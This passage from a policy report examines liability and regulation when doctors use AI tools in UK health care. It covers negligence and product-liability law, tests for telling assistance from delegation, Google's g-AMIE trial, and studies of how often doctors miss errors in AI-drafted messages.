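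A patient must also prove causation, meaning that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. In the potassium case this may be fairly easy, because an urgent repeat test would have shown whether the reading was real. Causation is harder to prove when the patient complains that a doctor misused AI or failed to use it. Clyde & Co notes that it may be difficult to reproduce what the system would have advised if the doctor had used it properly.

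A patient is in the worst position when the software was wrong but the doctor relied on it reasonably, perhaps because it had an excellent record and nothing in the notes contradicted its output. The doctor was not negligent, so a claim against the doctor fails, and the patient must seek compensation from the company that made or supplied the software.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

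Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how 2,000 US adults judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged a doctor more leniently for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient towards doctors who rejected the advice.

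*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) looked at missed diagnoses. Its 1,334 participants, also American adults, read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. If the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had not, about 73% sided with the patient. The figure was 50% if the AI had missed it too, and 56% if the radiologist had used no AI. For lung cancer, the corresponding figures were about 79%, 64% and 65%. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to make them more lenient towards the radiologist.

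These results support Medical Protection's worry about rejecting AI advice. The radiologist missed the same abnormality in every version, yet participants judged the miss more harshly when software had spotted it. They may have reasoned that the software's warning should have made the radiologist look again. That is sensible if its warnings are usually right, but a radiologist who dismisses a warning may have done nothing wrong if half of them are false alarms.

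The experiments are weaker evidence about England, where judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury, after hearing expert witnesses. Participants also read short accounts and answered alone, without the arguments and deliberation of a real trial. The findings may be better evidence of how a patient would react on learning that the software had been right, and therefore of who would complain.

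### Who pays when AI contributes to harm in the NHS

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* alongside the Commission's report on 10 September 2026. The guidance confirms that NHS Resolution's existing schemes cover negligence claims over care that involves AI. The schemes also cover staff who use AI without approval, such as a doctor who consults a chatbot she found herself, provided that they use it to care for NHS patients in the course of their employment. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence after a wilful departure from proper processes.

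This cover protects patients as well as doctors, because it means that somebody can pay compensation, but it puts little pressure on developers. NHS Resolution considers it "far more likely" that patients will sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the company behind the software. It tells organisations to make suppliers carry enough indemnity and to ensure the contract lets them recover money from the supplier. Otherwise, the organisations may bear costs that belong to the supplier. A large hospital trust can negotiate such terms, but a GP practice buying a standard subscription may have to accept the supplier's terms.

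Hospitals cannot pass their duty to patients on to a supplier. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect was the developer's fault, because its duty of care is "non-delegable". It must compensate the patient and then try to recover the money from the developer. But such a duty does not normally guarantee a good outcome, so a patient may have no claim if nobody was careless.

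Doctors in private practice depend on the terms of their own cover. Medical Protection's *New position* (2025) announced an underwriting position on AI and robotics in December 2025. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI", meaning policies that neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions. A private doctor should ask her indemnifier whether she is covered before using a new tool, because an uncovered claim may cost her a great deal.

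Lawyers and indemnifiers also want better records. Clyde & Co recommends that a clinician who uses a chatbot write down why she used it, what she asked, how she applied the answer to the patient and why she agreed with it. NHS Resolution wants organisations to know which version of a tool was in use at any time, and to keep the reasons for following or overriding its recommendations. GPs are unlikely to write forty such notes in a morning. The software could log its version and what it displayed, so that a GP would only need to record her reasons when a result is abnormal or she disagrees with the advice.

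### Suing the developer

A patient in Great Britain can in principle sue a manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 without proving fault, but must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. However, the Act mainly covers physical goods. Clyde & Co thinks that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, but that a chatbot might not. The patient could instead sue the developer for negligence, but would then need to prove that the company was careless, and its methods are hard for an outsider to examine.

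Lawton and colleagues explain that, even for a physical product, the court considers whether it was defective when it was supplied, so a faulty update may fall outside the Act. The producer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Suing the doctor takes less evidence, and her employer can pay. Claimants therefore have good reasons to sue her even if they think the software was mostly to blame.

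The European Union has rewritten its rules. EU countries must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*, it covers software and AI but applies only to products placed on the market after that date. Dental Protection picks out several changes that matter for clinical AI:

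- A company can be liable for an unsafe update, or for a system that becomes dangerous as it continues to learn.
- Courts may presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is at least probable.
- Companies cannot use a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person.

The directive does not apply in Great Britain, but Northern Ireland still follows EU product liability law under its post-Brexit arrangements. Dental Protection expects the new rules to apply there from 9 December 2026 even if Westminster has not formally written them into Northern Ireland's law. A patient harmed by a new product in Belfast could then have a claim against its developer that a patient harmed by the same product in Birmingham would not have.

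That difference may not last. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, published on 8 October 2026, provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products, however the supplier delivers them. It also proposes a presumption of defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, which the company could rebut. For harm that stays hidden for years, it would extend the final deadline for claims to 25 years. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report should follow late that year, so any new Act is some way off.

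Strict liability would have a limited effect on the potassium case. The maker could argue that it sold a tool for drafting messages, told every buyer that a clinician must check them, and so supplied a product as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. If a court accepted this argument, the GP's approval would protect the maker again. A court might be less sympathetic if the maker knew that its software could not read scanned letters and did not say so. Reform would help most where a clinician could not have caught the error, as with the dentist's X-ray.

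Negligence is more flexible than strict liability because a judge can consider what each party knew and did. This suits a case where the doctor, the practice and the company all made mistakes, but it does little to help a patient who cannot afford to find out what happened inside the company. The law can allow both kinds of claim, as it already does for physical products.

### Complaints to regulators

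Negligence claims can take years to emerge, so complaints to professional regulators are an earlier sign of who gets the blame. HSJ (2026) reported in July that the GMC had received eight complaints in 2025, each about a different doctor's allegedly inappropriate use of AI. The GMC closed six at triage and investigated two, with one investigation still open. It received six more complaints, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in the first part of 2026, and opened a full investigation into one of the five.

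These numbers show that patients or colleagues have begun to complain about AI and that the GMC will investigate some cases. They are too small to show much else. Two of the eight complaints (25%) led to investigations, but the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. Complaints came in faster in 2026, but if the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about three times in ten.

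The small number of complaints also does not show that doctors are using AI safely, because a patient who does not know that software was involved cannot complain about it. The man with high potassium would probably say that his GP had ignored his blood test, and since the log shows a doctor's approval, the GMC might record an ordinary complaint about poor care. Closing a complaint at triage does not prove that the doctor used AI well either, because the GMC investigates only concerns that could be serious enough to affect fitness to practise.

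It would be more useful to know what the doctors were alleged to have done. The published figures do not distinguish between pasting patients' details into public chatbots, which doctors control, and missing errors in software that their employers told them to use. Elish's worry would look better founded if most investigations were of the second kind.

### The workshop of February 2026

The PSA and the University of Bristol held an online workshop on 27 February 2026 about how to guide and regulate professionals who use AI. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 service users, 16 participants from regulators, one from an accredited register and four others. The organisers did not include practising professionals who use AI, the people most exposed to blame, because the National Commission was holding separate events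 for their professional bodies. But those who argued for protecting these professionals were mostly patients and regulators, who had less to gain from it.

The participants discussed five invented cases:

- A clinician accepts an AI tool's view that a patch on a woman's arm is of low concern. It proves to be melanoma, and the developers had trained the tool mostly on lighter skin.
- A student nurse attaches a monitoring system designed for adults to a four-year-old, and it does not flag a heart rate that is too slow for a child.
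- A radiographer cannot see the tumour that AI has marked on a scan.
- A dental clinic's AI cannot understand a man's accent, so he ends up in an emergency department.
- A social worker with a heavy caseload skims an AI summary that wrongly records suicidal thoughts. The entry triggers an unnecessary and distressing mental health assessment.

In the dental case, participants mainly blamed the developer, along with the clinic for failing to check what it was buying. In the radiographer's case, one group put most of the responsibility on the developer and the hospital unless he had failed to follow guidance. They were stricter with the social worker, whom they considered responsible for the accuracy of the record. This fits the principle of knowledge and control fairly well, since the social worker had been present at the conversation, while the radiographer could not see how the software worked.

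Nearly all participants wanted people to learn from mistakes, but they disagreed about blame. Some wanted "no-fault" learning, in which professionals could report errors without fear of punishment. Others thought this might encourage passive acceptance of AI, and that sometimes a person is at fault. One group suggested that a professional under pressure from the system could be responsible for an error without deserving a sanction. That seems right for the social worker. She should correct the record and explain herself to the man, and her employer should review her caseload. A few participants doubted that any learning culture would survive the threat of being sued.

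One participant said that a regulator would usually be unable to take up a fault with the software's developer and would therefore "focus on the organisation/individuals using/deploying" it. A crumple zone can form in this way without anybody intending it, because a regulator can act only against those within its powers, however the fault is divided.

Smith and colleagues think the danger is greatest when an employer requires or encourages AI, the professional has no real power to challenge it, and she keeps all the responsibility. They conclude that regulators cannot decide in advance who will be liable, but can say what a professional must do. She could have to make sure that a tool is approved for the task, follow the guidance on its use, check that the output looks plausible and report errors. Her employer would need to provide a way to report them. Participants also suggested guidance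 that professionals could show to an employer when asking for time to check the output, which might help the GP more than another reminder that she is responsible.

### Whether anyone would be left to answer to the patient

The National Commission's call for evidence drew similar complaints about the law. Between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group said that the legal framework on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Browne Jacobson. Minutes of the Commission's second meeting record agreement that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI. One finding listed by Patient Safety Learning is that responsibility should be shared, with every individual and institution understanding its own part.

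The obvious objection to sharing responsibility is that nobody ends up being held responsible. The doctor blames the software, the company points to its instructions, and the practice says it relied on both. An expert quoted in Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* expects parties to blame one another in this way, and says that contracts between them may already have moved the liability elsewhere. An injured man who has lost his job cannot spend years finding out which of them is right, and under the GMC's rule he at least knows whose decision it was.

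English law already covers much of how patients are compensated when responsibility is shared. If several parties wrongfully cause the same injury, the patient can generally recover the full amount from any one of them, and that party can then claim a contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. So the man could sue the practice and leave it to recover a share from the company. This works only if he can establish a claim against someone, which is why the gap in product liability matters. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, told Health Tech World that courts can resolve such disputes, but that early decisions will take time and be inconsistent.

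The objection has more force when the patient wants an explanation, because several organisations can each give him part of one. Supporters of shared responsibility can reply that shared does not have to mean vague. They can assign each duty to a named party before anything goes wrong, and require the organisation that treated the patient to answer first. In the potassium case the duties might look like this:

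| Party | What it could know or control | Its duty | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | That the software cannot read scanned letters | Tell buyers about known gaps and correct errors | The MHRA, if the product is a device; the practice, under its contract; a court |
| Practice | How many drafts each doctor gets and whether messages go out automatically | Allow time for checking, keep a log and answer first to the patient | The Care Quality Commission, which inspects GP practices in England; a court |
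| GP | What the patient's record contains | Read the draft and the record before approving an abnormal result, and report errors | The GMC; a court |

The Commission's final report goes some way towards this. It proposed shared responsibility and, HTN reports, recommended fines for manufacturers that break the law. These would give the MHRA more power over companies that the GMC cannot regulate. The Commission also asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring healthcare organisations together so that patients can get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. HSSIB supported shared responsibility on the understanding that lines of accountability would be clear.

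Contracts could still shift much of the responsibility back to doctors. A supplier with more bargaining power than a GP practice can require clinicians to verify every output, and the practice can pass that duty to its doctors without giving them time to do it. Each party would then have a named duty, but only the GP would be likely to breach hers. To prevent this, whoever assigns the duties has to check whether each party can carry them out. A practice that requires its doctors to check every draft should be able to say how long that takes and show where it fits into their working day.

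## How to tell when assistance has become delegation

A practice that gives its doctors time to check AI drafts still needs a way to tell whether a GP has assessed a draft or only approved it.

There are five plausible tests: who signs, whether the clinician can examine the basis of the output, whether she forms her own judgement, whether anyone can step in before the output takes effect, and whether the AI decides which cases a human sees. American, British and European rules already contain versions of most of these tests, though those rules are meant to regulate products and personal data rather than doctors.

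### Who signs

Under the signature test, use is assistive if a clinician approved the output. The test takes little effort to apply, works with any software and gives the patient the name of someone accountable for the decision.

A clinician can also pass this test without checking the draft. The GP who read only the first line of the potassium draft pressed "approve", just as the GP who checked it did. A company that wants its product to look assistive can add an approval button. The test is more useful when approval is missing, because a clinical message that reached a patient without any clinician's approval should be explained.

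### Whether the clinician can examine the basis

American device law uses this test. Since 2016 it has exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software qualifies. To qualify, software must work from ordinary medical information, such as a test result in the record, and not from images or raw signals. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not "rely primarily" on the recommendation.

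To meet that last condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs and how they developed and tested it. The output should also show what is missing. In the potassium case, a line reading "one scanned letter not read" would probably have prompted the GP to read the clinic letter that mentioned spironolactone.

In one FDA example, software that turns a blood analyser's electrical signal into a potassium level is a medical device. Another example covers software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. This software is not a device, provided the doctor can review the basis for the flag.

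The tool that suggests repeating the man's test in two weeks is a harder case, because it offers only one course of action. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Here the GP could also repeat the test today, stop a drug or send the man to hospital, so the tool would probably count as a device. The urgency of the decision might also make it one. The FDA thinks a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also thinks time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe much of health care.

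The FDA is right to connect independent review with time, but it considers the maker's intended use. A drafting tool sold for unhurried work could qualify for the exemption even if a practice gives its GPs thirty seconds to review each draft. A GP who can examine the basis for a draft may also never do so.

The basis test can also be too strict. A GP cannot examine how the laboratory's analyser arrived at 6.1, but nobody thinks she has delegated her judgement by believing it. A radiologist can look at the scan to check a tumour that software has marked, even if she doesn't know how the software found it. A better version of the test would require the clinician to have some independent way to check the answer, whether or not she can follow the software's reasoning.

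### Whether the clinician forms her own judgement

This test follows from the definition of assistive use, in which a clinician makes the decision. The test is hard to apply because nobody else can see her decide.

UK data protection law uses a similar idea. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions, with full effect from 5 February 2026. A decision taken with "no meaningful human involvement" counts as fully automated. If it also has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation responsible must tell that person about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention.

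The rules are stricter for health data. An organisation may use it to make a significant decision by automated means alone only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, explains meaningful involvement in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). (ADM is automated decision-making.) The human should:

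- review the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

These criteria apply every time, so checking a sample is not enough. The organisation should also record how the human was involved.

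The GP who reads one line of each draft has the authority and probably the training, but she does not consider the relevant data. By the ICO's criteria, the software decided that the man could wait two weeks. That decision is probably significant, because the ICO lists access to medical interventions among the effects to consider. Unless one of the exceptions applies, the practice may have broken data protection law by letting her approve drafts this way.

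The ICO also distinguishes a decision made by a system from the application of a rule that a human has already set. Its example is a shop that decides which payment cards to accept and has a machine apply the rule. Similarly, a practice could decide to send a standard message to anyone whose potassium is within the laboratory's range and who takes no drug that affects potassium. A computer that sends this message is applying the practice's decision, whereas software that assesses the whole record and classifies a result as harmless is making a decision itself.

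This distinction weakens the argument that a doctor who delegates has already used her judgement by testing the software on old results. The ICO considers that designing or building a system does not count as involvement in its later decisions, because that work comes too early to change a particular outcome. The same reasoning applies to testing. A doctor can predict what a fixed rule will do with the next patient, but not what software will do when she knows only that it has been reliable in tests.

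The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not final. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising, still described it as forthcoming on 13 November. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so the government could settle part of this question for health care without the GMC.

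### Whether anyone can step in before the output takes effect

The timing test separates a draft waiting for review from a message the software sends on its own. The ICO counts timing as part of meaningful human involvement, because a review after the organisation has applied a decision cannot change what has already happened to the person.

The European Union's AI Act has the fullest requirements for human oversight. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

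Article 14 does not yet apply to medical AI. On 24 July 2026 the EU published a regulation that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will apply to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. They will apply to stand-alone systems on the Act's list, which includes triage of emergency patients, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act does not apply in Great Britain, but companies that sell in both markets may build one product that complies with the Act.

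Article 14 is mostly about what the overseer is able to do, so a system may comply if she could override every output, even if she never does. A practice could likewise satisfy the timing test by holding each message for an hour and sending it unless somebody objects, even if nobody looks at it.

The test also assumes that waiting is safe. A draft about a potassium of 6.1 is dangerous if it sits unsent over a weekend. In some services, correcting a reply soon after it is sent may be good enough. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, the telehealth company Alan's chat assistant, which excludes high-risk conversations. A GP must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit it or take over the conversation. If the question is about a mild rash, waiting that long for a correction would usually do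 no harm.

### Whether the AI decides which cases a human sees

A doctor can judge every case she sees and still have delegated an important decision, if software chose which cases she sees. ASHABot, which Vedadi and colleagues also describe, answers questions from community health workers in India and passes those it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. The midwives make a real judgement on each question they receive, but a question never reaches them if the chatbot answers it confidently and wrongly.

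DERM, the NHS skin cancer software, works similarly when it discharges a patient without a dermatologist seeing the photograph. NHS England advises trusts to seek consent, which may also help them meet the data protection rule if it is explicit and covers the automated decision.

None of the American, British and European rules uses this selection test by name. The ICO comes closest. It rejects spot checks because the cases that nobody checks have no human involvement. The FDA's account of automation bias is also relevant, since it includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

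The selection test alone would classify too many things as delegation. It would include receptionists deciding who gets an urgent appointment and laboratories deciding which results to print in bold. A sorting system matters clinically when a low rank can change what happens to a patient, because they wait too long or nobody looks at their case.

### The tests applied

The table shows how each test would classify the versions of the potassium case and three common kinds of AI. The third version has two rows because its two GPs behave differently.

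| Use | Who signs | Can examine the basis | Forms a judgement | Can step in first | AI selects cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summarises the potassium result | Assistive | Assistive, if she can open the record | Assistive | Assistive | Assistive |
| AI suggests waiting two weeks | Assistive | Assistive, if she can check the reason | Assistive, if she weighs it | Assistive | Assistive |
| AI drafts the message and the GP checks it | Assistive | Assistive | Assistive | Assistive | Assistive |
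| AI drafts the message and the GP reads one line | Assistive | Assistive | **Delegated** | Assistive | Assistive |
| AI sends the message itself | **Delegated** | **Delegated**: nobody reviews it first | **Delegated** | **Delegated** | **Delegated**, if the GP sees only cases the AI refers |
| AI scribe | Assistive | Assistive while she remembers the consultation | Depends on whether she reads the note | Assistive, if the note waits for her | Assistive |
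| AI-drafted reply to a patient | Assistive | Assistive, if she can open the record | Depends on whether she reads the draft | Assistive | Assistive, unless AI also chooses which messages she sees |
| AI sorts scans by urgency | Assistive: a radiologist signs each report | Unclear: she may not know why a scan ranks low | Assistive for the diagnosis, **delegated** for the order | **Delegated**, if nobody reviews the order in time | **Delegated**, if a low rank means a harmful wait |

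One advantage of AI scribes over other clinical software is that the doctor heard the conversation and knows whether the patient said "no chest pain" or "chest pain now and then". Her memory fades, so a note she approves at the end of the day may get a much weaker check than one she reads before the patient leaves. The Australian advice to review the output during the consultation or as it ends is therefore better than a general instruction to check.

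In its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England expects clinicians to review the output and correct it where necessary before anyone acts on it. It also runs a registry where suppliers certify that they meet standards for clinical safety, technology and data protection. The registry can help a practice choose a product, but it cannot show whether doctors read the notes the scribe produces.

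In its response to the National Commission, the RCGP (2026) asked that AI products label the recommendations they generate, keep an audit trail of clinicians' reviews and prompt clinicians to check the output. It also argued that a supplier's demonstration should not count as sufficient training or shift legal responsibility to the doctor.

If an AI scribe leaves out an allergy and no clinician reads the note, the harm may come later, when another doctor prescribes and treats the note as a colleague's account of the consultation. The MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025) describes newer assistants that go further by giving patients their own record of a conversation and advice based on it. If no clinician reviews that advice, use of the assistant is delegated under every test except perhaps the selection test.

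When a doctor sends a patient a reply drafted by AI, no later clinician is likely to catch a mistake in it. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, but may exempt software that helps a professional assemble discharge instructions. Drafting software is close to the discharge software if the doctor reads the reply, but if she sends it unread, the patient has in effect received the software's advice directly. The difference matters only when the reply has clinical content, since telling a patient the surgery's opening hours involves no clinical judgement.

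The tests conflict most when software sorts scans. A radiologist reads every image and signs every report, so the diagnosis is hers. But if the software misses a bleed in the brain and ranks the scan last, she may open it too late, even if she then diagnoses the bleed immediately. The ranking has little effect on patients if the department clears its list every hour, but a large effect if low-ranked scans wait for weeks. The Swedish mammography trial used a milder form of sorting, in which AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists read each scan. The FDA regards any software that analyses medical images for a medical purpose as a device, regardless of who reads the images afterwards.

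### When a doctor signs without time to check

Four of the five tests classify the use in the fourth row of the table as assistive, because a doctor signed, had access to the record, could have stopped the message and saw every case. Only the judgement test shows that the software made the decision.

The rules divide in the same way. The GMC holds the GP responsible because she approved the draft. The FDA may find the product satisfactory because its maker intended the review to be unhurried. The maker could tell a European regulator that the GP was able to override the product. But under the ICO's draft criteria, the practice has probably made an automated decision about a patient's health.

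These conclusions are compatible, because a doctor can be accountable for a decision she did not make. The GP may therefore have to defend to the GMC a decision in which, under data protection law, she had no meaningful involvement. The patient has a right to know that the decision was automated and to ask for a human to reconsider it, but he is unlikely to use those rights when the record shows a doctor's approval.

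None of the ICO's five criteria covers time, although reviewers need it to take the relevant data into account. A practice could get some evidence from its own logs, which can show more convincingly that a review did not happen than that it did. If a GP approves forty drafts in ten minutes, she has spent an average of 15 seconds on each, which is too short to open and read a clinic letter. But if a draft stayed on her screen for two minutes, she may have been answering the phone.

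An employer could get better evidence by putting a few deliberately wrong drafts in the queue and seeing whether doctors change them, with a safeguard to stop any from reaching a patient. Some doctors would resent this, but an employer that relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes ought to know whether they can do so at the pace it has set.

### Google's trial of supervised history-taking

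Vedadi and colleagues at Google tried to design a service with a clear division between the AI's work and the doctor's from the start. They tested g-AMIE, a chatbot that questions a patient by text but leaves individual medical advice to a doctor who reviews the case later. Advice meant any patient-specific diagnosis or recommendation about treatment, tests or lifestyle.

The system first takes a general history, then asks questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses, and finally summarises the history so that the patient can correct it. A second AI program screens each reply for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary. A third writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The reviewing doctor sees the note and draft message beside the full transcript, and can edit either one, send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

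The team tested this arrangement on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. For each case, g-AMIE, one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and one of a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants took separate histories. The clinicians were under the same ban on giving advice. More experienced primary care doctors then reviewed the results without knowing whether a human or the AI had taken the history, and independent doctors rated the work.

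| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations with no individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first (automated rating) | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message accepted by the reviewing doctor, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

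Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. But the reviewing doctors found the work demanding, partly because the AI wrote longer notes than the clinicians did.

Their review did not reliably improve the diagnosis. Their edits made g-AMIE's diagnosis better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13, and improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 (counts converted from percentages). Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this may partly be regression towards the mean, since good work has less room to improve and more room to get worse. The independent raters also thought the patient message had not been edited appropriately in 43% of g-AMIE cases.

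The review was still useful in ways that a score for diagnostic quality may not reflect. Interviews and examples showed reviewers correcting invented details and adding safety advice. The reviewers also worked under artificial limits, with no specific training in the task and no way to question the patient directly, as many doctors would when a history did not make sense.

The comparison between the AI and the clinicians is weaker than it looks in the table. The clinicians were doing an unfamiliar task by text, whereas doctors are trained to connect their questions with a diagnosis they are then free to discuss. Google paid for the study and employed most of the team. The actors followed scripts with known answers, whereas real patients forget things and change their minds. However, the system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model, so a current version might well take better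 histories.

By most of the five tests, g-AMIE is assistive. A doctor sees every case, can read the transcript, approves every message and can stop the advice. The reviewers' frequent edits suggest that they were forming their own views. But the questions came from g-AMIE. In one case, its note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so an inflamed gallbladder was rated as less likely. A reviewer could catch that omission by checking the transcript, but not a symptom that g-AMIE's questions had never covered. The service therefore leaves the advice to a doctor but delegates much of the investigation behind it.

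The study also shows how hard it is to define the line in words. Three raters used a written definition to judge whether each of 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations contained individual medical advice, and they agreed only 80% of the time. They also had more time to decide than a doctor has during a consultation.

### What a regulator would have to write down

A doctor cannot apply five tests to each of forty drafts. She needs a few instructions based on them, and they have to cover the days when she is behind. A regulator could write something like this:

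- Before you approve AI output about an abnormal result, a new symptom or a change of treatment, open the part of the record it depends on and decide what you would do.
- If you do not have time, leave the output unapproved. If the patient cannot wait, ask a colleague to look at the case now.
- Let messages go out unread only under a fixed rule that your practice has written down, with a named person who answers for it.
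- If software sorts your work, find out how long a low-ranked patient can wait, and regularly look at some of the cases it ranked low.
- Let AI settle any other clinical matter only if a regulator has authorised the product to work without review.

The GP might be able to follow these instructions in the 20 minutes her practice allows. If eight of her forty results are abnormal and each takes two minutes, she can check those in 16, and a fixed rule can deal with most of the rest. The rule must use the laboratory's range and the patient's list of drugs, not the AI's assessment of which results matter, or the AI will be deciding which patients she considers. The rule will still sometimes miss a patient who needs attention. For example, someone who started spironolactone last week needs another potassium test soon even if the latest result is normal, but a drug mentioned only in a scanned letter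 will not be on the list. The practice has to find such gaps before it relies on the rule.

If twenty of the results are abnormal, she needs 40 minutes, and the practice has to find that time. Telling her to leave work unapproved would at least make the shortage visible to her manager, whereas a quick approval hides it.

Examples would help more than further definitions. The FDA's guidance contains dozens, often in pairs that differ by one feature. For instance, one tool predicts a patient's general risk of heart trouble, and another predicts that risk for the next 24 hours. The royal colleges could write similar examples for each specialty. The RCGP has already asked for UK-wide guidance on AI in general practice that addresses each use separately.

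Even a GP who follows every instruction will usually see the AI's suggestion before she has formed her own view. For the most dangerous results, a regulator could ask makers to hide the suggestion until she has entered a provisional plan. This would make it much clearer that the judgement was hers, but it would take up some of the time the software was meant to save. The extra step is worthwhile only if doctors who see the suggestion first often miss its errors.

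## Whether doctors who review AI output catch its errors

Any rule that lets AI assist as long as a doctor checks its output depends on how well doctors check. In experiments, doctors often miss the AI's errors. They also reject a fair amount of its correct advice, a problem that rules about checking tend not to address.

### The arithmetic of review

A doctor who can correct a wrong output can also spoil a right one. Suppose an AI system errs in a share *e* of cases, reviewers correct a share *c* of those errors, and they wrongly overturn a share *r* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is:

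*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

The first term is the AI errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. Review makes the service more accurate only if *r* is below *ec*/(1 − *e*).

If software makes errors in 20 of 1,000 drafts (2%) and reviewers correct 60% of those errors, they fix 12 drafts. If they also spoil more than 12 of the 980 correct drafts, or about 1.2%, patients receive more wrong messages than they would without review. This limit falls as the software improves. At an error rate of 0.2%, the limit for the same reviewers is about one correct draft in 830.

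The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but some are worse than others. If leaving a dangerous potassium level for two weeks is ten times as bad as calling a healthy man in for an unnecessary test, reviewers could wrongly overturn about 12% of correct drafts and still do more good than harm. Rewording a correct draft does not count against them if it stays correct. Trials of review should therefore report which errors doctors caught and what they did to correct outputs, but few report both.

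### Mistakes in drafts and notes

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the case of the GP with her forty drafts. Twenty American primary care doctors were given 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and asked to edit the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

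In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. Yet 90% of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy. If GPs missed the same share of errors from software that is wrong 2% of the time, about 13 wrong messages in every 1,000 would reach patients, even if the GPs never introduced an error into a correct one.

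The study is small, and the doctors knew that no patient would read their replies. It had no comparison group writing replies without AI, so some of the doctors might have missed the blood clot anyway. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, which is probably a higher share than in most practices. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors' vigilance fell because most of the drafts were sound, so doctors who see fewer faulty drafts in practice may miss a larger share of them.

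Careful editing may also use up the time that the software saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors at a rural American health system, and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. If that is right, a practice would save time only if its doctors edited the drafts less carefully than they should.

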